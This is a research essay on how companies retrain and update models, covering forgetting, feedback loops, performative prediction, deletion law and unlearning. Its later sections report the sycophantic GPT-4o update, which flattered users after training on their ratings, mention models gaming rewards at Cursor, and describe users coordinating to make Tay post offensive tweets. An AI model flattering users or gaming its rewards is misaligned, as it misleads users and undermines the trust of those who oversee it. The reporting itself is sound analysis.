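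Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a fact the model almost never produces. If the model outputs a new prime minister's name correctly once in a million attempts, training needs about a million attempts to find one to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can supply the name directly. Reinforcement learning may therefore work well for improving skills a model already has in some form, but it doesn't remove the risk of forgetting when the developer needs to add new facts.

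### How much of industry practice does forgetting explain?

Click models are less prone to forgetting because their data stream mixes many tasks. In any minute, some users search for yarn and others for car insurance or flights, so training on new data is close to training on all of these together. Many weights are also specific to one ad or user, which limits interference. A click model can still forget a pattern that disappears from the data for a long time, such as the demand for flowers around Valentine's Day.

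Old clicks also matter less, and a company may want its model to forget those that no longer reflect what users do. *ReLoop2* (2023) describes incremental training as a common choice for recommendation models in production, which suggests that forgetting doesn't usually ruin them.

A general assistant has to keep its old skills, because algebra doesn't change and a user may need a language that hardly anyone has used with the assistant for months. Learning from all its conversations should protect common skills better than fine-tuning on one narrow task, since the conversations cover many subjects. Rare skills would be much less safe. If one request in a million involves a particular language, ten million conversations contain only about ten examples of it. Refusals of rare but dangerous requests would be at risk for the same reason.

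How much a model forgets depends on which examples it trains on. A company can replay old data on any schedule, so forgetting is no reason to update a model weekly instead of every minute. A model warm-started nightly on new data alone can forget a great deal, while an online learner that replays old examples may forget little. Netflix includes older data in its daily updates to limit forgetting.

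Periodic retraining doesn't always preserve old knowledge either. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a production system that predicts how fast training jobs will run on different computers. It retrains every night on only the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts. Forgetting also can't occur between versions of the standard decision-tree models that teams retrain from scratch. It therefore explains little of why teams periodically retrain ordinary business models. Convenience and the cost of releases are better explanations, and both the Berkeley engineers' accounts and the cost formula point to them.

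Forgetting probably matters much more for large language models, although developers can control it during planned updates. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a way to continue a model's original training on new text, in which developers raise the learning rate again, gradually lower it, and replay a small fraction of the old text. In tests on models with up to 10 billion weights, this matched retraining on all the old and new text together. The paper also reports that a good learning-rate schedule can reduce computation to between a half and a third of what retraining from scratch requires. These results concern large, planned batches of text and don't show that a model could safely learn from each conversation. Developers are exploring other ways of updating weights for that purpose.

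### When a company can't keep its old data

Replay is difficult when a company can't store all its past data. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) gives autonomous driving, medical devices and predictive maintenance as examples.

Their method, ReCL, reconstructs training examples from the model itself. A network's final weights θ contain traces of the data that shaped them. Under certain conditions, the weights are approximately a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output Φ on its training examples. ReCL starts with random inputs xᵢ and adjusts them, along with their coefficients λᵢ, to minimize

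‖θ − Σ λᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

As this distance shrinks, the inputs come to resemble the old examples. ReCL then mixes them with the new data, as in ordinary replay.

Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on public image datasets by adding it to six existing methods, including elastic weight consolidation and replay from a small store. It reduced forgetting in each case. A 2026 version of the work used Bosch's own data, including measurements from a high-volume precision-machining process, and the Munich Center for Machine Learning reports large improvements there too. This is good evidence that continual learning methods can be useful in a factory that can't keep all its past data.

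The theory behind ReCL excludes networks with some common components, such as bias terms, which are constants a network adds to its sums. ReCL also reconstructs as many examples as the earlier tasks contained, so each update takes more computation as the history grows. A company that can legally and cheaply store even part of its old data would probably do better to replay the real examples.

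## What happens when a model trains on behaviour it has influenced?

Real examples can still mislead a model if earlier versions of that model influenced which examples exist. A recommender that picks every video a user sees learns how the user responds to those videos and nothing about the rest. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls this exposure bias. A missing click doesn't always mean a user dislikes an item, because the user may never have seen it.

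### Learning only from what users see

Suppose two yarn shops compete for one ad slot. Users would click on the first shop's ad 5% of the time and on the second's 6% of the time, but the model has no data on either ad yet. It shows each ad 100 times and gets five clicks for the first and four for the second. An ad with a true click rate of 6% gets four clicks or fewer by chance in 28% of such trials. From then on, the model always shows the ad with the higher estimated click rate. The first ad collects thousands more views, while the second never appears again, so its estimate stays at 4%.

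Neither updating more often nor retraining from scratch can correct this estimate, because no version of the model gets the data it needs. Tests on recorded clicks don't reveal the error either, since nearly all of them are on the first ad, which the model predicts well. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites an experiment in which new models trained or tested on such records correlated strongly with the model that had been choosing the items.

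A model can underrate even an item that users have seen many times. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a second form of exposure bias, which comes from competition. An item that usually appears beside popular alternatives gets fewer clicks than it would beside less popular ones.

The simplest remedy for the yarn ads is random exploration. If the slot gets 100,000 views a day and the model shows the second ad in a random 5% of them, one day's data will be enough to estimate that ad's click rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. That is probably precise enough to reveal the mistake. If the second ad's true click rate were 4%, the exploration would lose 50 of the day's 5,000 clicks.

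Thompson sampling is a less wasteful method. For each ad, it randomly draws a click rate that is plausible given the data so far, then shows the ad with the higher draw. After four clicks in 100 views, the second ad's rate is so uncertain that it would be shown about 43% of the time against an ad known to have a rate of 5%. As views accumulate, the draws cluster around the true rates and the worse ad gradually stops appearing.

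### Do recommendations narrow over time?

In the yarn example, users' tastes stay the same and only the model's information is incomplete. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues simulated a user whose tastes also respond to recommendations. At each step the user sees 5 of 100 items. A number μ represents the user's interest in an item, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Clicking adds a small amount δ to μ and not clicking subtracts it, with δ differing between items.

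For an item with μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, which raises interest further. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommendation methods for 5,000 steps, and four of them soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most. The fifth, which picked items at random, also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

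A recommender given the user's exact interests changed them faster than two that had to learn them by exploring. Adding a little noise to its scores sped up the change, because the noise surfaced items whose appeal could grow faster, but a lot of noise slowed it down. A growing supply of new items worked better for the methods that explored. When the number of new items grew with the square root of time, interests stopped drifting under random selection and nearly stopped under a method that always showed unseen items first. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, as many as it showed. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining continuous random exploration with a steadily growing pool of items.

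In the simulation, clicks reinforce interest by assumption, so the results can't show how often real tastes behave this way, and some people get bored of seeing the same thing.

Simulations with scheduled retraining also find narrowing. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Each simulated user followed a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently, and the recommender periodically retrained on the results. With that probability held fixed, individual variety fell over time under every recommender tested. Comparing users only at the end could hide this decline, because those who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied tastes. An earlier simulation, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation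 Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), found that regular retraining on influenced data made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations correspondingly more useful.

### What exploration costs a real platform

Meta measured the drawbacks and benefits of exploration separately on Facebook Watch, its video service. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) divided users into four groups. Some saw exploratory videos, which made up about 6% of what they were shown, and some got recommendations from a model trained on responses to such videos.

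| What users got | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Exploratory videos, but a model that didn't learn from them | −0.53% |
| No exploratory videos, but a model that learned from them | +0.28% |
| Both | No significant change |

Exploratory videos worsen the experience of the users who see them, but the resulting data can benefit everyone the model serves. Meta's exploration favored creators similar to those a user already liked, and purely random videos would probably have worsened the experience more. With both parts in place, the number of creators users engaged with repeatedly rose by 3.5%.

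Ordinary trials can miss some of the benefit of exploration because both groups of users draw on the same collection of videos, so a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group soon reaches the other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on a Google short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. Over three months, reserving some slots for new and little-watched videos raised the number that became popular by about half, whether "popular" meant 10,000 or 10 million positive interactions. The count excluded interactions from the exploration itself. In a separate four-week trial, randomly removing part of the collection reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time.

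Exploration doesn't require online learning. Su and colleagues also tested a ranking method, similar to Thompson sampling, that recalculated its uncertainty only once per training run. They write that most industrial recommendation models train in batches and are redeployed daily or several times a day. This is further evidence that periodic updates are the norm even in recommendation, where online learning is unusually common.

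### When a prediction changes the outcome

Exploration fills gaps in the data, but a prediction can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose a platform forecasts a video's daily views and promotes videos with high forecasts. One video would get 10,000 views without promotion, and each forecast view adds half an actual view. If θₜ is the current forecast in thousands, a model retrained on the resulting views will forecast

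θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ

The forecasts start at 0, rise to 10,000, 15,000 and 17,500 views, and eventually settle at 20,000. A forecast of 20,000 views produces exactly 20,000 views, so retraining gives the same model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a model performatively stable. It would pass any test of accuracy, even though half of the views exist only because of the forecast.

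Their general theory describes a model with weights θ. Once the model is in service, its users produce data with a distribution D(θ). Retraining finds the weights with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ) and makes them θₜ₊₁. Whether this process settles depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the model influences the data. If the weights move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which data points would have to move to turn one into the other.
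- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the weights or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ means the loss rises more steeply away from the best weights, so a change in the data moves them less.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below one and retraining converges to a single stable model. In the views example, with a loss of half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5. If each forecast view added 1.5 actual views instead, the forecasts would go from 0 to 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and keep growing until the size of the platform's audience limited them.

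The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces that condition with a different limit on how strongly predictions affect the data.

A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But a forecast of 66.7% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. A company that optimized accuracy while accounting for its own influence could likewise gain accuracy by making its users more predictable.

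Retraining can also swing back and forth without settling. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, students just below such a cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it. A model retrained on these results could rate students like those who were helped as low-risk. The school would then withdraw the help, and the next model would rate such students as at risk again. At the cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction has a large effect, so no value of ε is large enough to describe it.

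### Deploying after every update or after many

A company that keeps training a model can choose how often to deploy the new weights. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares greedy deployment, after every example, with lazy deployment, after many examples. Both converge to the stable model if ε < γ/β. In its simulations, greedy deployment generally did better when the model had little influence on the data, and lazy deployment did better when it had a lot.

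The views example shows why. Each greedy update moves the forecast θ towards 10 + εθ, a target that moves with the forecast. The average step is therefore proportional to 10 − (1 − ε)θ. When ε is 0.9, the pull towards the stable forecast is a tenth as strong as without any influence, but individual results vary just as much. Lazy deployment keeps the target fixed while the model averages out this random variation.

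Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also simulated a bank whose loan applicants adjust their details to get better credit scores. Lazy deployment did much better than greedy deployment, even though the model's influence was far above the limit for guaranteed convergence. Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases. In theory, making the squared error 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many greedy deployments, but only about 10 times as many lazy ones if the number of examples collected before each release grows with the square of the number of releases so far.

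These results support periodic deployment when a model strongly affects its own data. But Farina and Perdomo show that small, frequent updates can be more stable than full retraining. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. A model fully retrained on only the latest data alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. A model updated in small steps stays near ½, where about half the outcomes are 1, and no fixed forecast would have done better on those data.

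They prove a general version of this result for any online algorithm whose regret per example shrinks towards zero. If a company serves each request with a randomly chosen past version of the model, that mixture becomes stable, however strongly the model influences the data. The theorem doesn't show whether users are better off.

Periodic retraining therefore usually slows the loop down but doesn't remove it. In the version of the views example that never settles, the forecast rises from 0 to 81,250 in four rounds. That takes four hours with hourly retraining, if viewers respond quickly enough, and four weeks with weekly retraining. The weekly schedule gives the team several chances to notice the rise and stop it, but the extra time helps only if the team measures something that reveals the problem.

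### Can a penalty control the loop?

Changing the training method can also keep forecasts from growing without limit. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a penalty on large predictions, a common technique called regularization. With a penalty of strength λ, the views example in which each forecast view adds 1.5 actual views becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (10 + 1.5θₜ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the forecast settles at 20,000 views. The forecast for a second video, which would get 20,000 views without promotion, settles at 40,000. Both forecasts are too low, since the videos get 40,000 and 80,000 views, but they rank the videos correctly by their own appeal. Hardt proves that retraining can recover such a ranking even when the model's influence is much stronger than the items' own appeal.

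This works if promotion affects every video equally. Suppose a third video would get only 8,000 views on its own, but each forecast view adds 1.7 actual views. Its forecast settles at 8,000/(2 − 1.7), or about 26,700 views, which puts it above the first video. Hardt also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. A recommender that stops showing the second yarn ad breaks this assumption, so exploration is still needed even with a penalty.

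Language models can also influence their future training data, which may include text they wrote. In Hardt's analysis, if each round of training uses 90% text from the latest model and 10% new human text, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving about a tenth of the original gap after 22 rounds. But if the developer keeps all the old data and adds the same mixture each round, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), and shrinking it to a tenth takes around ten billion rounds. Keeping old data protects a model from forgetting, but here it also preserves old mistakes. The analysis assumes unlimited data and models that fit them perfectly, so the exact numbers won't carry over to real systems.

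### What happened to Tay?

Users can also distort a model's data on purpose. On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company apologized two days later for Tay's offensive tweets. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability.

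It isn't clear that the weights of Microsoft's chatbot Tay ever changed, so it may not be an example of online learning going wrong. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". In its apology, Microsoft said it had expected Tay to improve through more interaction, but it didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users asked Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both repeated their phrases and learned them.

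A chatbot can repeat a phrase on request without learning anything. If Tay reused phrases later, it could have stored them as text, with no change to its weights. Some of its answers looked scripted, such as its nearly identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

Tay is better evidence that people will quickly attack a public chatbot, and that testing beforehand may not reveal how they will do it. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the system, according to the apology quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025).

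If a model learns continuously, attackers can see within minutes which messages work and adjust. With weekly retraining, they have to wait for the next version, and the company has time to find and remove their messages. If nobody looks for those messages, the new version will still learn from them.

### How user approval made GPT-4o sycophantic

Ordinary users can push a model in a bad direction without meaning to. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which is known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

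This happened under batch training. OpenAI had trained the update as a separate version, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning that combined several reward signals. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

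A small change in how rewards are weighted can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes flattery more likely.

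OpenAI's other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

The tests before release mostly supported the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

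The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had trained on. A model that learns to win approval by flattering people should do well in such a trial. Similarly, the yarn-ad model passes its tests because they rely on the same incomplete data as its training.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it reduced the problem without changing any weights, by editing the system prompt (instructions in the model's input). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

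OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to describe even small updates publicly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

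Users rated ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI trained a new version partly on those ratings, then withdrew it within days. This was only one round of feedback and training, so it doesn't show how far a model would drift over many rounds. The makers of Cursor, a coding assistant that learns from its users, have also caught models gaming their rewards.

Continuous updates would have made the problem harder to catch before release. An automatic release gate would have relied on standard evaluations and user ratings, and both favored the sycophantic version. The only warning came from people who had spent time talking with the model.

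## How do deletion and consent rules affect models that learn from users?

When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it discarded everything the model had learned in the update. A person who asks a company to delete their data wants a more selective change, which researchers call unlearning, in which the model loses only what it learned from them. European and US law give people some rights to deletion, but legislators mostly had databases in mind, and how far those rights apply to a model's weights is still unsettled.

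### Do the weights contain personal data?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organization to erase their personal data if, for example, the organization no longer needs it, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. There are exceptions, such as for data needed in a lawsuit. The organization must act without undue delay and normally has one month to report what it has done, or three for complex requests.

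If a user who clicked the yarn ad makes a valid deletion request, the search engine company has to delete the click from its logs. Whether it also has to change the model depends on whether the weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The opinion concludes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if the risk that someone could extract a person's training data from it and the risk that queries could produce such data, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering any method that people are reasonably likely to use.

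By this test, a small click model whose features are common words and ads might well be anonymous. A recommender that stores an embedding under each user's ID probably isn't, and a language model that can output someone's phone number clearly isn't.

If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to them and the company only has to delete the logs. If they aren't, the company's obligations are much less clear. When a company has trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators can order it to erase the affected data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators should weigh the seriousness of the violation against the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy, and can consider whether retraining would be enough. The EDPB's opinion gives less guidance on people who validly consented and later withdrew. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't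 make the earlier training unlawful, so the dispute is over whether a company that keeps serving the same weights is still using that person's data.

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has explicitly defined personal information to include information held in AI systems that can output it. Consumers can ask a business to delete what it collected from them, and the business has 45 days to respond, with one 45-day extension allowed. The statute doesn't specify what deleting information from a model's weights would involve.

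The EU may soon change its rules on using personal data for AI. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus package, which is separate from the part on AI products that took effect in July 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new Article 88bis would let companies develop and operate AI using personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. A May draft had deleted this provision, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026).

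Sensitive data, such as health records, would be allowed in training data only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Filtering an online learner's outputs is much easier than making it unlearn data.

People disagree about how much protection would remain. Cornelißen writes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the companies' interests would automatically win and that the safeguards named in the text already apply. The governments kept the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so regulators could still apply the EDPB's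 test to weights. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow.

### Orders to destroy whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy entire models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app developer, over allegations that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. One commissioner said in MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* that the agency had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms.

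In March 2022, a court approved an order settling a case against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. According to the FTC, the companies had collected children's data without parental permission. They had to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" with those data.

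The phrase "in part" affects online learning more than periodic retraining. A company that retrains from scratch would lose the versions that used the children's data, but it could train a replacement on everything else. If the weights had been updating continuously since 2014, every version after the first child's record would come partly from that record. The company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before that record, if it had one.

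The FTC now seems less inclined to order companies to delete data and algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletion "more extreme measures", although he said all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). Two recent FTC settlements, with Disney and the dating site OkCupid, required no deletion. OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. Although nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, it still deleted the photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, and certified this to the FTC in April 2026 (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

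### Removing one click from ten weeks ago

Suppose a user clicked on the yarn ad ten weeks ago and now asks the company to remove that click from an online learner. The company could try to look up the change that the click made to the weights and subtract it. In the earlier example, the click raised each of three weights by 0.0847 and the predicted click rate from 15.3% to 18.9%.

Subtracting a deleted click's original update doesn't fully remove its effect, because later updates started from the changed weights. Suppose the click raised each weight by 0.0847, and the next user saw the same ad and didn't click. The model had predicted an 18.9% chance of a click, so each weight fell by 0.0189. Without the first click, the prediction would have been 15.3% and each weight would have fallen by only 0.0153. Subtracting 0.0847 therefore leaves each weight 0.0036 too low. After ten weeks, a huge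 number of updates depend slightly on that click, and the company has no simple way to correct them all.

To remove the click exactly, the company has to restore the last checkpoint from before it, delete the click from the log, and train on the following ten weeks again. New data keep arriving during the replay. If the system trains r times as fast as data arrive, it catches up after

70 / (r − 1) days

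At 20 times live speed, the replay would take 3.7 days. A large company could do this for one request. But if requests came in every day and it replayed ten weeks of data for each day's batch, it would need about 70 times the computation of ordinary online training. Handling the requests together once a month would reduce this to about three times. But some users will want data from two years ago removed, and then each monthly replay has to cover two years. The company would be retraining on its accumulated data every month and learning online only between runs.

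| Practice | How the company removes a ten-week-old record | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch every month | Deletes it from storage before the next run | None |
| Warm start every month | Deletes it from storage, then starts again from fresh weights or a checkpoint older than the record | Ten weeks of data or more |
| Online learning | Deletes it from storage, restores a checkpoint older than the record and replays the rest | Ten weeks of data |

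If a company retrains from scratch every month, a model trained on a deleted record keeps serving users for another 15 days on average, plus the time needed to train and test its replacement. That is close to the one month the GDPR normally allows for responding to a deletion request, although the GDPR doesn't say that waiting for the next training run is acceptable. The company also has to delete the old checkpoints it keeps for emergencies, since they were trained on the record too.

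A warm start, which begins training from the previous model's weights, is riskier because it can look like a clean retrain. If the previous model learned from a record that has since been deleted, that record may still influence the new model through those weights, even though it is no longer in the training data.

How long that influence lasts depends on whether later data changes the same weights. For the yarn ad, each later view with the same three features shrinks the leftover effect by about 4%, so it halves roughly every 18 views and soon becomes negligible. If only this user's data had changed a weight, the influence would remain indefinitely. In a recommender, the company can delete that user's embedding directly, but a language model has no weights that belong to one person and could be deleted the same way.

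Replay also requires the company to keep everyone else's data, which retention limits can prevent. The Kurbo order, for example, prohibits the companies from keeping a child's data for more than a year after the child last uses the app. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't replay ten weeks, so removing the click exactly would mean losing most of what the model had learned since. Short retention periods reduce the harm from leaks but make exact unlearning harder for any model that isn't regularly retrained from scratch.

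### Splitting the data to make deletion cheaper

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) presents SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for exact removal by limiting how far a record's influence can spread. SISA divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by voting. It also divides each shard into slices. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, with a checkpoint saved before each slice is added. To delete a record, the company returns to the checkpoint from before that record's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

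With ten equal shards, one deletion affects a tenth of the data. If there are many slices and each stage makes the same number of passes over its data, retraining from the last checkpoint before the deleted data was used takes on average two-thirds of the shard's normal computation. One deletion therefore requires about a fifteenth of the computation of full retraining.

The saving shrinks quickly when the company handles several requests together. If K requests fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

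S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

Five deletion requests affect about four of the ten shards, and twenty affect almost nine. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a harder task, it was 1.36 times as fast.

SISA can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from only part of the data. The loss was small on the simpler tasks. On ImageNet, starting from a network already trained on other images kept the loss small, but this helps only if nobody asks to remove those images. Running ten models also takes more computation than running one. A large language model's abilities depend on training a single network on an enormous amount of text, so splitting all of its training into shards would probably reduce quality and increase computation too much. A developer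 could use SISA only for a small final stage that trains on user data.

### Does approximate unlearning last?

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. One common method reverses the usual update on the records to be forgotten:

w ← w + η∇ℓ(w; x, y)

The plus sign raises the loss on those records instead of lowering it. Developers usually add ordinary training on other data so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. This method takes far less computation than retraining, but a model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold the information behind it.

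Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that compressing a language model after unlearning can bring back the removed information. They tested models before and after storing each weight with only four bits, a standard way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression. These methods change the weights so little that rounding often gives the same values it would have given before unlearning.

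Further training can restore unlearned knowledge too. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. For one leading method, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of it. This is a serious problem for a model that learns during deployment, because its normal updates are also further training. A company could remove a user's data, pass its own tests, and have some of the information return within days without anyone trying to recover it. The experiments removed whole subjects, not one person's records, so they don't show how often this would happen with an ordinary deletion request.

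*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough method, which adds noise to the weights after unlearning and then trains the damaged model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and the method took 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining did. That would make an occasional large removal less demanding, but the method still takes far too much computation to run for every request.

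The EDPB treats unlearning as one of several possible safeguards and doesn't say how complete it must be. A regulator that only tests whether people can still extract the data by reasonable means might accept an approximate unlearning method. The evidence above suggests that the regulator should repeat the test after the company compresses the model or trains it further.

### What users and businesses agree to

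AI companies write their data terms for models that are trained in batches. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. If a user later opts out or deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves the data out of future training runs but doesn't remove it from runs that have already started or models it has already trained. This policy is easy to follow when each run has a start date and a fixed dataset. But a model that trained on messages seconds after users sent them would usually have learned from a chat before the user opted out or deleted it, so leaving the chat out of future training would have little effect.

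OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed training on consumer chats unless the user opted out, and OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default and human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Both companies excluded business customers' data from training by default.

The EDPB also suggests that companies wait a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. This safeguard is optional, but it conflicts with learning from each message as it arrives. The opinion says regulators may consider whether a system that adapts to a person's inputs changes the service only for that person or for all customers. Users are more likely to expect their inputs to change only their own service.

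Excluding businesses removes some of the most useful data, since their chats are full of specialized work and expert corrections. They are excluded mainly to protect confidential information. Suppose a law firm uses an assistant to prepare an unannounced merger, and training on its chats stores the two companies' names in weights that all customers share. A trader at another firm could then ask the assistant which companies are about to merge. With online learning, the model could reveal the merger that afternoon. Periodic retraining gives the developer weeks to filter out such details, and the merger may be public before the next version appears.

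Language models sometimes reveal their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that it had memorized word for word. Most came from public web pages, many of which probably appeared repeatedly in the training data. A detail that a customer mentions once is less likely to be memorized, but a firm working on a merger would mention the merger many times.

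Differential privacy can limit this risk. During training, the developer caps how much each customer's data can change the weights and adds random noise. The standard guarantee is that for any set of possible models R,

P(R with the customer's data) ≤ e^ε × P(R without them) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. A small ε means that nobody can learn much about a particular customer from the weights. However, it also means that the model can't reliably learn a fact that only one customer has taught it, even when that customer would like it to. A private adapter for each customer avoids this conflict by keeping what the model learns from one firm out of everyone else's weights.

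### Which came first?

Privacy law can't be the original reason for periodic retraining. Companies were training models in batches long before the GDPR took effect in 2018 or the FTC settled with Everalbum in 2021, and much periodic retraining uses data that aren't personal, such as Walmart's sales totals. Privacy law also hasn't stopped Google from training its ad models online, even though they depend on people's behavior.

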